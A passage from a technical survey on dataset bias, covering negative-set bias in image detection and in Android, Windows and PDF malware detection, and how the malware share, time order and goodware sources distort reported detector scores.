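Adding thousands of pictures of empty lakes to the negative set would expose a classifier that recognizes boats by the water around them, but it would also make the set less representative. A dataset of limited size can't fully test for such shortcuts and also fully represent the negative class. The problem is smaller in object detection, because every boat picture also provides windows that contain only water.

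Torralba and Efros didn't test whether the negatives were sufficient, because doing so in general would take a huge number of labelled, unbiased negatives. Newer benchmarks instead question multimodal language models, which take pictures as well as text, about absent objects that the scene makes plausible. *RelCheck* (2026) describes one of these benchmarks, POPE, which uses the question "Is there a {object} in the image?" and picks the absent objects at random, from the most common categories, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. An example of the third method would be asking about a boat in a picture of a lake. Each method gives a different negative class for the same pictures.

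*From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) describes benchmark tests that edit an image to delete an object from a scene where it belonged, leaving its surroundings unchanged. This is similar to the boat example, since a model that relies on context will still predict that the object is present.

### Borrowing and mining negatives

To reduce negative set bias, Torralba and Efros propose adding negatives from other datasets. This broadens the negative class but has a drawback they don't discuss. If only the negatives are borrowed, a classifier can use the look of the other datasets' images as a shortcut for "not a car", just as a foreign look became a shortcut for "abnormal" in the breast-screening study. Borrowing positives as well would make the source a weaker clue.

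They also suggest mining hard negatives, an idea they credit to Mark Everingham. The dataset's makers run a few standard recognition programs over a very large set of unlabelled pictures and collect the ones the programs label as containing a car. People then remove the real cars, leaving only the pictures the programs labelled wrongly.

Torralba and Efros note that collecting negatives from the mistakes of existing algorithms biases the dataset against those algorithms. Suppose programs A and B each wrongly flag 1% of car-free pictures, but not the same ones. If a benchmark takes its negatives from A's mistakes, A will get all of them wrong and B will do much better, though the two are equally good on ordinary pictures. Using several programs to find negatives spreads the penalty among them, but a new program that makes different mistakes still has an advantage.

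This matters less for training data, where the point is to correct a program's own errors. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, used the idea on a large scale. SAM 3 is a model from Meta that outlines every object matching a short phrase, such as "striped cat". To train it, the team had a language model propose phrases for things that were not in a picture but that SAM 3 was likely to accept. They then measured how the number of these hard negatives per picture affected the model:

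| Hard negatives per picture | Deciding whether the thing is there | Locating it when it is there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 62.4 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 62.9 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 62.4 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 62.8 |

The middle column is the correlation between the model's yes-or-no answers and the truth, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column is an F1 score out of 100. Hard negatives greatly improved the model's judgement of whether something was present but did not improve its ability to locate it. Most of the gain came from the first five hard negatives. The team ran this comparison on its own benchmark, which also contains hard negatives, so some of the gain may come from training on negatives chosen in the same way.

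### Open set recognition

Borrowing and mining both add negatives, but Scheirer and colleagues assume that nobody can add enough. In closed set recognition, every class in the test also appears in training. In open set recognition, the test includes classes that were absent from training, so "unknown" has to be a possible answer. Scheirer and colleagues treat object detection as a special case of open set recognition with one class of interest.

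They measure how open a problem is by counting classes:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes)).

If a program is trained on 100 classes to detect one kind of object, the openness is 55% when the test has 1,000 classes and 86% when it has 10,000. The formula is only a rough guide, because it gives −41% when the test has the same 100 classes as training and nothing is unknown.

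Their main argument concerns how a classifier treats images far from its training data. A linear classifier represents each image as a point in a feature space and divides that space with a plane. If dogs are on one side and frogs and birds are on the other, the classifier labels everything on the dog side a dog, however far it is from the dogs in the training set. It may therefore label a raccoon a dog, and ordinary training doesn't discourage this because the training set contains no raccoons.

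Scheirer and colleagues therefore add a penalty. They define open space as the region far from the training examples, and open space risk as the fraction of the "dog" region that is open space. Their method looks for the classifier f that minimises

(open space risk of f) + λ × (errors of f on the training data),

where λ sets the balance between the two. In practice, they train an ordinary linear classifier and add a second plane, parallel to the first, on the far side of the known dogs. Only the slab between the planes counts as "dog". The program then moves both planes to balance the two kinds of risk.

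This limits the errors in only one direction, because the slab extends infinitely in every direction parallel to its planes. Scheirer and colleagues argue that the slab's share of the space approaches zero as the region considered grows. But real images aren't spread evenly through the space, and an image of a raccoon is more likely than a random point to fall near the images of dogs.

Testing has the same difficulty. To simulate unknown classes, researchers have to leave some classes out of training and test on them, so the "unknown" classes are always ones that somebody has already thought of and collected. Scheirer and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing at several levels of openness.

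### Verified negatives

In large collections, an image with no label for an object may still contain it, so the missing label doesn't prove that the image belongs in "everything else". Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019) planned *LVIS*, a dataset of 164,000 images with more than 1,000 categories. Checking every image for every category would have taken over 164 million decisions.

The LVIS dataset gives each category its own positive and negative sets of images. In the positive set, annotators mark every instance of the category, except in some crowded images that they flag as incomplete. The negative set contains images where annotators have confirmed that the category doesn't appear. To build it, the team picks random images from outside the positive set, asks up to five people whether the category is there, and rejects an image if anyone says yes. They continue until the set reaches 1% of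 the dataset, or about 1,640 images.

If a detector reports a car in an image that belongs neither to the set confirmed to contain cars nor to the set confirmed to contain none, scoring ignores the detection. The detector isn't told which images belong to which sets, so it has to look for every category in every image. Open Images, a collection of 1.9 million pictures, has used the same design since its fourth version.

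The limited checking seems to affect accuracy only slightly. Gupta and colleagues took three detectors trained on COCO, a dataset whose annotators labelled all 80 categories in every image, and scored them with both sets of labels. Each detector's average precision for locating objects differed by less than one point between the two sets. In a simulation, raising the number of negative images per category from 50 to 5,000 lowered average precision by about two points. The ratio of negatives to positives still matters, but far less than in the false-alarm example above.

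Verified negatives establish that each "no car" label is true, but they don't make the negative class representative, because LVIS takes all its images from COCO. They also help evaluation more than training. *A Benchmark of Long-tailed Instance Segmentation with Noisy Labels* (2022) points out that some objects in LVIS have no annotation and that training can treat them as background, so an unlabelled car can become an example of "not a car".

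Even for simple questions about whether an object is absent from an image, the answers need checking. *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses a corrected version of the COCO part of POPE because the original had wrong labels and ambiguous cases.

### Detectors that can answer "none"

Newer detectors take a written description instead of choosing from a fixed list of categories, so users can ask for anything, including objects that aren't in the image. *What "Not" to Detect* (2025) reports that these detectors do poorly on two benchmarks with descriptions of absent objects, because the detectors' developers assumed that the target would always be present.

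*Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (Yang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) explains how training leads models to draw a box even when the object is absent. If every training picture contains the object, a random box will sometimes overlap it and earn some credit, while the answer "none" is always wrong. Yang and colleagues tried training on a mixture of pictures with and without the object. The models learned to refuse, but they also refused far more often when the object was there, because saying "none" is easier than drawing an accurate box.

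They therefore changed the rewards. When the object is present, a good box earns 1, a bad box earns 0 and "none" earns −1. When the object is absent, "none" earns 1 and anything else earns 0. They also gave the absent cases less weight in training.

Here too, the ratio the experimenter chooses affects the result. One of their benchmarks has three present objects for every absent one, and they argue that a higher overall score on their tests means a strictly better model, but which model scores higher can depend on that ratio. Suppose one model gets 60% of present objects and 80% of absent ones right, and another gets 68% and 40%. The first scores higher overall at three to one (65% to 61%), but the second scores higher at nine to one (65% to 62%).

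SAM 3 uses a separate component to estimate the probability that the named thing is anywhere in the picture. Other parts of the model estimate whether each candidate region matches it, assuming that it is there. The model multiplies the two numbers, so a low presence score suppresses every region. In the team's comparison, this component raised the correlation score for judging presence from 0.77 to 0.82, while the score for locating objects fell from 65.4 to 63.4.

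The presence score can also suppress objects that are in the picture. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) tested the model on pictures of glass objects. The model accepted 93% of the pictures with the prompt "glass" but only 1% with "seethrough object". Yet its internal map of the object's location overlapped the correct region almost equally well for both prompts (0.878 and 0.840, where 1 is a perfect match). Fixing the presence score at 1 recovers much of the lost performance, but the model can then no longer report that nothing matches the prompt.

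Look-alikes also remain a problem. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) describes a picture of a toy bird with tiger stripes. SAM 3 outlined the bird when asked for a "toy tiger", and so did a language model that used SAM 3 as a tool and inspected the result. *T-Rex-Omni* (2025) lets the user supply a small negative class for each search by showing the detector pictures of what it should ignore, such as muffins that look like dogs.

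Users can also change the negative class without meaning to. In *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors on 4,400 forest pictures with no people in them, many of which showed lost clothes, bags or shoes. They asked each detector to find either a "person" alone or a person and five kinds of belongings, and counted how often it reported a person, both before and after training it further on forest pictures.

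| Detector | Original, "person" only | Original, with belongings | Retrained, "person" only | Retrained, with belongings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundingDINO | 3,977 | 1,467 | 5,172 | 301 |
| GLIP | 89,942 | 91,457 | 27,913 | 3,172 |
| OmDet-Turbo | 3,686 | 2,642 | 3,790 | 1,375 |
| OWLv2 | 0 | 0 | 216 | 216 |

Naming the belongings cut the retrained GroundingDINO's false reports by a factor of 17. It made no difference to OWLv2, which processes each phrase separately. A plausible explanation for the drop is that a detector labels a jacket on the ground "person" when it has no better label to give it. Most of GroundingDINO's false reports did overlap a belonging. But the retrained GLIP made about 25,000 fewer false reports, and only about 4,000 of the eliminated reports were on belongings, so Kim and colleagues think that naming more objects also changes the detector's predictions in other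 ways. Naming belongings can also cause a rescue team to miss someone, because the detector may label a person "clothes".

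## The case that malware datasets differ

Pendlebury and colleagues contrast malware with images in one sentence of their 2019 conference paper's related-work section. They call the dataset bias that Torralba and Efros described "distinct from our security setting where there are fewer benchmarks". They add that the negative class for images, such as "not cat", "can grow arbitrarily", and they think this is less likely with malware.

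They cite no evidence for the two points and do not test them experimentally. An extended version of the study, with Zeliang Kan as first author, uses twice as many apps and adds tests on Windows programs and PDF files. It repeats the sentence almost word for word, still without an experiment on either point.

"Grow arbitrarily" could mean that there are endless kinds of non-cats, while goodware comes in fewer kinds. It could also mean that a researcher can add any number of non-cats to a dataset, with no set limit. The second reading fits the rest of the paper better, because much of it is about the ratio of malware to goodware.

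Two sentences earlier in the conference paper, Pendlebury and colleagues give a third difference, that concept drift is less of a problem for images and text than for Android malware. They don't list it among their reasons for setting Torralba and Efros aside, though their experiments support it far better than the other two differences.

### Reconstructing the argument

The following argument is a reconstruction. Its parts come from Pendlebury and colleagues and from later work by an overlapping group, but none of these researchers combined them to defend the sentence.

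An app is a separate file, and an app store offers a finite number of them on any given day. The store's goodware could therefore be listed and sampled at random, whereas nobody could list everything that isn't a cat. Random sampling would also let researchers estimate what share of the store's apps is malicious. Precision and F1 depend on that share, so a test set has to match it for those scores to reflect real-world performance.

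Torralba and Efros found bias by comparing datasets that had the same aim. Malware researchers have few datasets they can compare this way, so they have to find and remove the bias within a single collection. They can do this if the collection includes both malicious and benign apps and records when each one appeared. Pendlebury and colleagues chose Android because AndroZoo met these conditions and because they could reproduce the published detectors.

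The point about the negative class is the stronger half of the argument because, if it holds, the data themselves differ. A shortage of benchmarks makes bias harder to detect but doesn't change the bias.

Miranda, Gimenez and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing Android Malware Datasets*, treat apps as a population to sample, much as a pollster treats voters. As Chow and colleagues describe it, the method starts from the textbook formula for a margin of error and corrects it for a population of limited size. For a margin of error e at 95% confidence, the sample needs

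n₀ = 1.96² × 0.25 / e²

apps if the population is infinite, and

n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1)/N)

if it contains N apps. With a margin of one percentage point, n₀ is 9,604. Chow and colleagues had records of about 430,000 apps that appeared on Google Play between 2021 and 2023 and were also in AndroZoo. For a population of that size, n is about 9,394. (The full method asks for more, because the margin has to hold for several traits at once, such as file size and requested permissions.)

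It hardly matters whether the population is finite, because a sample from an infinite one would need only 210 more apps. Random sampling works for apps because there is a list to draw from, and it would work about as well if the list were a hundred times longer. The 2019 claim would therefore be stronger if it rested on the fact that goodware can be listed, rather than on the population being small or no longer growing.

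### How much Android software is malicious?

If apps form a population, it should have a malware share. Pendlebury and colleagues collected four estimates for Android, and the extended version updates one of them:

| Where the estimate comes from | Malware share |
|---|---|
| A major security company, in confidential emails | about 6% |
| AndRadar, a 2014 study of alternative app stores | about 8% |
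| Google's Android security report for 2017 | 6–10% |
| AndroZoo's own records, almost 8 million apps | 18.8% |
| AndroZoo's own records in 2023 | 16.3% |

They chose 10%, roughly the average of the first four, and allowed each month to vary between 8% and 12%. They also avoided a lower share because it would have left too few malicious apps per month, and adding more goodware would have taken too much computing time.

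The AndroZoo figures probably overstate the share of malware in app stores. Chow and colleagues found that Google Play supplied 95% of AndroZoo's goodware but only 29.5% of its malware. About 16% of the malware was in VirusShare, which collects almost nothing but malware. If 16.3% of AndroZoo is malware and another 9% is grayware (the extended version's figure), then, leaving out grayware, about 6% of the Google Play apps are malicious, compared with about three quarters of the apps from everywhere else.

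Chow and colleagues also used Miranda's method to sample apps that appeared on Google Play between 2021 and 2023. Even with a lenient rule that labelled an app as malware if two scanners flagged it, only 206 of the 26,947 apps (about 0.8%) were malware. Plausible malware shares for Android therefore range from below 1% to almost 19%, depending on the store, the years and the labelling rule.

In the extended version, Pendlebury and colleagues warn that 10% malware is not a universal benchmark and advise researchers to reassess it regularly. Chow and colleagues found that the share of malware in AndroZoo is not consistently 10% from month to month. They still use 10% because they have no better figure, and they think finding the true share would require help from industry.

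The share of malware chosen for a dataset affects how well detectors score. Chow and colleagues built two datasets from the same years of Google Play apps, one with 42% malware and the other with 10%. Both had 19,645 malicious apps, and only the amount of goodware differed. All five detectors they tried had a lower AUT on the dataset with 10% malware, by between 0.14 and 0.28. DREBIN, a widely used detector, fell from 0.59 to 0.43. It scored 0.09 on the sample with 0.8% malware, but that number exaggerates the effect of the share, since 206 malicious apps over three years also give a detector very little to learn from.

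### Base rates

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) had already applied the arithmetic behind these drops to programs that watch a computer system for break-ins. The base rate of something is how common it is, and the fallacy is to ignore it when interpreting a test result.

Axelsson illustrates the base-rate fallacy with a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are ill and the test finds 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being ill (99 out of 10,098). Axelsson concludes that false alarms limit the performance of intrusion detection systems, since attacks are also rare.

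The same calculation works for malware. If the malware share is π, the recall is r and the false positive rate is f, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

Take a detector that finds 90% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of goodware, and run it on 100,000 apps:

| Malware share | Malware flagged | Goodware flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81,000 | 100 | 99.9% | 0.95 |
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% | 0.94 |
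| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% | 0.90 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | 0.15 |

Every row uses the same detector. Its scores change only a little when malware makes up between 10% and 90% of the data, but at 0.1% malware, eleven out of twelve alarms are false. For even half of its alarms to be correct at 0.1%, the detector would need a false positive rate of 0.09%, one eleventh of its current rate.

This detector's precision would be between 85% and 95% across the range of malware rates that Pendlebury and colleagues collected, 6% to 18.8%, so it matters little which of those estimates is right. At the 0.8% that Chow and colleagues found on Google Play, its precision would be 42%. A test set with 10% malware would therefore greatly overstate the precision of a detector that only scans Google Play.

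Pendlebury and colleagues distinguish the base-rate fallacy from the bias they study, which comes from testing on an unrealistic share of malware. A researcher commits the fallacy by reporting recall and the false positive rate, both of which may be correct, while forgetting that most software is harmless. Precision and F1, which are usually recommended instead, are accurate only if the test set has a realistic share of malware. F1 is a suitable measure, but it is still misleading when computed on a test set that is 90% malware.

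### Why "not cat" has no correct share

The precision formula for a cat detector requires π, the share of items that are cats. For whole photographs, that share depends on who took them, and for the windows within a photograph there is no true share.

An app store has natural units because each app is one item. This is the best argument for the 2019 claim, and it gives malware researchers a standard for test sets that image researchers don't have.

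But the contrast depends partly on how specific the task is, whatever the data. A camera that opens a cat flap has a base rate, because someone can count how many of its pictures in a month show a cat. "Recognising cats" in general has no base rate, and "detecting malware" in general has a similar problem. Pendlebury and colleagues note that malware is a minority among Android apps and in network traffic but the majority in some records of software downloads. A detector for an app store and one for a company's downloads therefore need different test sets, even if they look for the same malicious code. Malware researchers have an easier time because they usually know where their detectors will run.

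### The three constraints

Pendlebury and colleagues turned these ideas into three rules for splitting a dataset into training and test data. Each app s has a date, time(s). They split the test period into equal slots, usually months.

- **Time order.** Every training app must be older than every test app: time(sᵢ) < time(sⱼ) for each training app sᵢ and test app sⱼ.
- **Matching periods.** Within each test slot, the goodware and the malware must come from the same period. The same should hold for the training data.
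- **Realistic share.** The average malware share in the test data, δ, must be as close as possible to the estimated share in real use, σ̂. For Android they set σ̂ at 10%.

Earlier researchers had proposed time order, and Pendlebury and colleagues added the other two. Time order matters because malware comes in families of closely related programs. With a random split, the training set will probably contain at least one member of almost every family in the test set. A detector that has seen one variant can easily recognise the others, but in real use it will also have to detect families that didn't exist when it was trained.

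A detector can learn a shortcut if the malware and goodware in its dataset come from different periods. Each Android release adds new functions, so if all the malware is from 2012 and all the goodware is from 2016, a detector can separate them by checking for functions that exist only in newer versions. The dataset used for MaMaDroid, an Android malware detector, had a fault of this kind. Its malware came from periods between October 2010 and May 2016, but its goodware came only from part of 2013 and from March 2016. The dataset was also about 81% malware, with 35,493 malicious apps and 8,447 harmless ones.

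Only the test data needs a realistic share of malware, because researchers are free to train on whatever mix works best. Pendlebury and colleagues wrote an algorithm to choose that mix. It sets aside the last few months of the training data, trains the detector on the rest with less and less goodware, and keeps the mix that scores best on the months it set aside, as long as the error rate stays below a limit. For MaMaDroid it chose a training set with 50% malware. This cut the malicious apps that MaMaDroid missed from 5,689 to 2,689 but raised its false alarms from 274 to 4,160. Its average F1 over the test period rose from 0.32 to 0.53.

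All three rules depend on the apps having correct dates and labels. Pendlebury and colleagues checked 25,000 apps and found that the AndroZoo date always matched the date the app first appeared on VirusTotal. Fu, Pei and Tanha (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning for Android Malware Detection on a Time-Stamped Dataset*, still used a procedure to verify the dates in their new dataset. Their detector reached an F1 of 0.89 when tested in time order. Chow and colleagues found that the same detector can score quite differently on two datasets that follow all three rules, so the rules don't remove every bias.

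### Measuring performance over time

Pendlebury and colleagues summarise a detector's monthly scores as a single number, the area under time (AUT). The formula averages the scores of neighbouring months, so the first and last months count half as much as the others. A detector with F1 scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 has an AUT of 0.5, slightly below its plain average of 0.53.

AUT is a single number, so it can't show how a detector's score changes over time. A detector that scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in successive months has an AUT of 0.6, and so does one that scores 0.6 every month. A company that retrains its detector every month would prefer the first, while one that never retrains would prefer the second.

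The length of the test can also change which detector performs better. In 2019, Pendlebury and colleagues found that a neural network using DREBIN's features kept its performance best over two years. In the extended version of the paper, they tested the same kind of network, DeepDrebin, against DREBIN over four years. DeepDrebin was ahead after two years (0.64 to 0.61) but level after four (0.49 to 0.50), and they withdrew the general claim that the network was more robust.

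Chow and colleagues describe a related weakness, which they call temporal luck. They trained detectors on one year of the Transcendent dataset and tested them on the next, for four pairs of years. MalScan had AUTs of 0.45, 0.42, 0.53 and 0.83, and DREBIN had 0.71, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.80. MalScan scored higher only on the last pair, so a researcher who tested on a single pair could rank either detector first. Chow and colleagues recommend repeating the test on several periods and reporting the mean AUT with its standard deviation, which gives 0.72 ± 0.06 for DREBIN and 0.56 ± 0.16 for MalScan.

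### What the 2019 experiment found

Pendlebury and colleagues tested these ideas on 129,728 apps from AndroZoo dated from January 2014 to December 2016, including 12,735 malware apps. They mainly used two detectors. DREBIN lists features found in an app's files, such as the permissions it requests, and gives each one a weight. MaMaDroid models the order in which an app's code calls Android's own functions. In the original papers, DREBIN had an F1 score of about 0.94 and MaMaDroid had one of up to 0.99.

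The usual test was ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data at random into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until every part has been the test set. Pendlebury and colleagues compared this with three other ways to arrange the data in time. The table shows F1 for each, with either 10% or 90% malware in both the training and the test set.

| Arrangement | DREBIN, 10% | MaMaDroid, 10% | DREBIN, 90% | MaMaDroid, 90% |
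|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Test apps older than training apps | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Goodware and malware from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Test apps newer than training apps | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The bottom row, with 10% malware, is the realistic case. DREBIN's F1 there is 0.58, compared with 0.91 under cross-validation. MaMaDroid's is 0.32, compared with 0.97 in the setting closest to the one its developers reported.

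The scores in the two columns with 90% malware barely change from row to row, but this doesn't show that the detectors are robust. A program that flagged every app as malware would have a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 0.95. In the bottom row, DREBIN scores slightly lower than this program and MaMaDroid slightly higher. With 10% malware, the same program would score 0.18.

MaMaDroid's F1 falls from 0.97 to 0.32 when both the malware share and the time order of the data are corrected, but how much of the drop each accounts for depends on which is corrected first. Correcting the malware share first lowers F1 to 0.83, and correcting the time order then lowers it to 0.32, so time seems to be the main problem. If the time order is corrected first, F1 drops only to 0.96, and the malware share then accounts for almost all of the loss. The high malware share hides the effect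 of time because a detector can score well by flagging nearly everything.

DREBIN's score falls from 0.91 to 0.58 even though the malware share is 10% in both tests, so the whole loss comes from the passage of time. This is strong evidence that malware changes quickly, but it isn't evidence about the negative class.

The share of malware in the test set had little effect on the F1 of detectors trained on 10% malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised the share from 10% to 90%, DREBIN's F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.62 and MaMaDroid's from 0.32 to 0.33. Both detectors had few false positives. DREBIN wrongly flagged 965 of roughly 65,000 harmless apps, or about 1.5%. It lost more from missing about half of the malware, and recall doesn't depend on the share. Detectors trained on 90% malware flagged far more harmless apps, so their F1 depended much more on the share. When DREBIN was trained this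 way, its F1 was 0.94 with 90% malware in the test set and 0.45 with 10%.

Pendlebury and colleagues also tested how much of the loss new labels could recover. Each month they labelled the 1% of apps that DREBIN classified with the least confidence and retrained it. This took 709 labels over two years and raised its AUT from 0.58 to 0.71. Labelling every app, about 72,000, raised it to 0.82. Most of the loss was therefore due to out-of-date training data, although even monthly retraining on everything didn't restore the 0.91 it scored in cross-validation.

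### Later tests

These results are old and the detectors are older, but the pattern has held up. In the extended version, Pendlebury and colleagues used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. With 10% malware, DREBIN's F1 fell from 0.85 under cross-validation to 0.47 under time-ordered evaluation, and DeepDrebin's fell from 0.84 to 0.36.

*Moirae* (2026) reports a similar decline for later detectors trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 and tested on apps from each of the next five years. The accuracy of one detector, CL-Malware, fell from 92.5% on apps from 2017 to 61.5% on apps from 2021. The paper also introduces a method in which a team of AI agents runs each app and judges its behaviour without any training on labelled apps. The method's accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% across the five years, though it missed about 23% of the malware from 2021.

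If that result holds up, drift may depend on how detectors learn as well as on changes in malware. What counts as harmful behaviour, such as stealing messages, probably changes more slowly than the code that carries it out. But the comparison isn't entirely fair to the older detectors, because the AI models behind the agents were probably trained on text written after 2021, which could include descriptions of the malware in the test. That would break the rule that training data must predate test data, and it's much harder to check for a language model than for a detector with a known training set.

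### Who follows the constraints

In *Impact of "TESSERACT"*, McFadden, Kan and colleagues (2024), several of whom co-wrote the 2019 study, counted how researchers had used it. Of the papers that cited the study and corrected for bias, 34 corrected only for time, 17 only for the malware share, and 27 for both. Ten papers used AUT.

Researchers have been readier to split their data by date than to use a realistic share of malware, perhaps because an app's date is in its record and the share has to be estimated. *Don't Trust Us* (2026), which describes an Android detector designed to protect users' privacy, trains on older apps and tests on newer ones, and presents this as a realistic setting. But 43% of the training apps are malware, and the test data have a similar share. For the detector in the base-rate table, moving from 43% malware to 10% would lower precision from 98.5% to 90.9%. With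 a false positive rate of 5%, precision would fall from 93% to 67%.

### Windows programs and PDF files

The 2019 sentence is about malware in general, but the case for it relies almost entirely on evidence from Android. Chow and colleagues call Android the only area of malware research with large, dated collections of both goodware and malware. Android also has official stores, whereas Windows programs come from many places and nobody keeps a central list.

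In the extended version, Pendlebury and colleagues tried their method on Windows programs and PDF files. They couldn't find enough evidence to estimate a realistic malware share for either, so they kept each dataset's existing mix. Malware made up about 37% of the Windows files, which came from EMBER, and about 6.5% of the PDFs. They suggest that EMBER's size and variety of sources make its share credible, but a large, varied collection can still have whatever ratio its makers chose.

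They also found much less drift. A detector trained on three months of the Windows data had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months, and the PDF detector had an AUT of 0.97 over ten weeks. They attribute this to Windows developing more slowly and the PDF format being stable, and add that ten weeks may be too short for drift to appear in the PDF data.

Android apps can be counted, and the share that is malware is known. Both advantages are mostly missing for other kinds of malware. A researcher who tests a Windows detector has to pick a ratio of malware to goodware without knowing the right one, much as Torralba and Efros had to with cars.

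## The case that malware datasets have the same bias

The three constraints from the 2019 study control when the apps appeared and what share of them is malware, but not where they came from. The APIGraph dataset follows all three, yet Chow and colleagues found 99.99% of its goodware on Google Play and 82% of its malware in VirusShare. This source mismatch lets a classifier score well by telling the two sources apart.

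Researchers train malware detectors on whatever goodware (harmless files) somebody found convenient to collect, rather than on goodware in general. That choice determines what a detector classifies as harmless, just as the choice of photographs in an image dataset determines what counts as "not a car". This is true even if the world contains a limited amount of goodware, because people can sample a limited population as badly as an unlimited one.

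Malware datasets may even be more biased than image datasets, because malware researchers commonly collect malicious and benign samples from different sources. In a typical image benchmark, the pictures without a car come from the same collection as the pictures with one, so a picture's origin doesn't reveal its class. The breast-screening study was unusual for images because it took all its normal exams from one place and most of its abnormal ones from others.

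### Warnings from security researchers

Security researchers raised the problem before the 2019 paper. In *Building a Benign Data Set*, a talk at the BSidesLV security conference, Brandon and Seymour (2017) described dataset bias, "especially negative set bias", as common knowledge among people who use machine learning to classify malware. They announced a standard for benign datasets and a sample dataset designed to reduce the bias. The talk shows that practitioners were already applying Torralba and Efros's idea to goodware, under the same name, though a claim of common knowledge isn't a measurement of the bias.

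Like Pendlebury and colleagues, Brandon and Seymour point to a shortage of benchmarks, but they draw a different conclusion from it. They argue that security researchers often can't release their data, so few people check whether a detector trained on one dataset works on another. On this view, the shortage hides the bias and is no reason to expect less of it. According to the abstract of a 2017 Black Hat talk, *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, almost all published detection rates come from training and testing on different parts of a single data source.

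*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from the previous decade's leading security conferences for ten mistakes. Two reviewers judged each paper, and a third helped settle disputes. Sampling bias, essentially the review's name for dataset bias, was at least partly present in 90% of the papers. Shortcuts were present in 20%, but the true figure could be higher, because the reviewers couldn't always tell whether a classifier used them when a paper didn't try to explain the classifier's decisions.

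Arp and colleagues found at least three of the ten mistakes in each of the 30 papers. The papers weren't a random sample, and only six were about malware detection, but one of those six was the 2019 study itself. Three of Arp and colleagues' eight co-authors, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and Cavallaro, had also worked on the 2019 study. When they called the image case "distinct", they evidently didn't mean that malware datasets represent the world well.

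### Windows files as goodware

The clearest early experiment was on Windows programs. *An Investigation of Byte N-Gram Features for Malware Classification* (Raff, Zak and colleagues, 2016) studied detectors that look for short runs of consecutive bytes in a file. These detectors can be built without knowing how a program works, and earlier papers had reported accuracies of 95% or more for them. Raff and colleagues started with the 200,000 six-byte runs that occurred in the most files. A linear classifier then gave each run a weight, and most of the weights were zero.

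They built two separate collections. Group A followed most earlier studies in taking malware from VirusShare and goodware from Microsoft Windows itself. Its training set had 175,875 malicious files and 269,431 harmless ones, and all but 1,195 of the harmless files came from Windows installations. The goodware for testing came from Windows 8, which they left out of the training set so that no version of Windows would be in both.

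Group B came from an industry partner and had 200,000 malicious and 200,000 harmless files for training, and about 77,000 files for testing. The partner's collection was meant to represent the programs on desktop computers, but left out Microsoft's own. Raff and colleagues also tested both classifiers on Open Malware, a collection of 81,733 malicious files.

The table gives results in percent. Accuracy counts the two classes equally, so a program that flagged every file would score 50.

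| Trained on | Accuracy on Group A | Accuracy on Group B | Open Malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 99.7 | 68.1 | 96.9 |
| Group B | 87.3 | 94.5 | 81.1 |

The Group A classifier was almost perfect on its own kind of data and poor on the partner's. Raff and colleagues think it had learned to detect files that came from Windows instead of malware. It labelled a file malicious unless it found signs of Microsoft, and the first features it picked included fragments of "Microsoft Corporation". Its high score on Open Malware fits this explanation, since all of those files were malicious and none came from Windows.

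The classifier also flagged harmless non-Microsoft programs as malware. The few in Group A came from a freeware site and two sets of programming tools. The classifier flagged 43% of the freeware and 39% of the tools, even though it had trained on these files. If it detected the same share of malware in Group B as in Open Malware, its 68.1% accuracy on Group B means that it flagged about 61% of Group B's goodware.

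Holding out Windows 8 didn't help, because the company's name appears in every version of Windows. A larger dataset from the same source doesn't help much either. When Raff and colleagues trained on about five times as many of the partner's files, accuracy on Group A rose only from 84.4% to 87%.

The test probably overstates how badly the Group A classifier would do on a real desktop. Real computers contain many Microsoft programs, which it would correctly label as benign, and Group B has none. The malware also differed between the groups, so unfamiliar goodware doesn't explain the whole loss. Still, the classifier trained on the partner's more varied goodware lost only 7 points when tested on the other group, while the one trained on Windows files lost 32.

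### Later detectors on unfamiliar sources

Newer Windows datasets show a similar gap. Thirumuruganathan, Deniz and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Sampling Bias in Cybersecurity with Unlabeled Data*, trained a classifier on UCSB-Packed, a collection of about 341,000 Windows programs, and it had an F1 of 0.986 on other files from that collection. A classifier trained on EMBER scored 0.725 on UCSB-Packed. About 68% of UCSB-Packed is malware, so if the test set had the same mix, flagging every file would have scored 0.81.

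To detect this kind of bias before it does damage, Thirumuruganathan and colleagues use a version of Name That Dataset. They pool the training data with unlabelled files from where the detector will be used, and train a second classifier to tell the two apart. If it does no better than chance, the training data are probably suitable. A high score is a warning but, as with images, does not prove that the bias will do harm.

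They blame several data collection habits, including mixing apps from Google Play with apps from Chinese stores and gathering harmless web addresses from .edu and .gov sites because those are easy to label. The second habit is a clear case of negative set bias.

Thirumuruganathan and colleagues recovered much of the loss by using unlabelled files from the new source. They had a classifier guess the files' labels and added the files with the most confident guesses to the training set. The better of their two methods raised the F1 on UCSB-Packed from 0.725 to 0.938, so the EMBER classifier's failure came largely from its training data.

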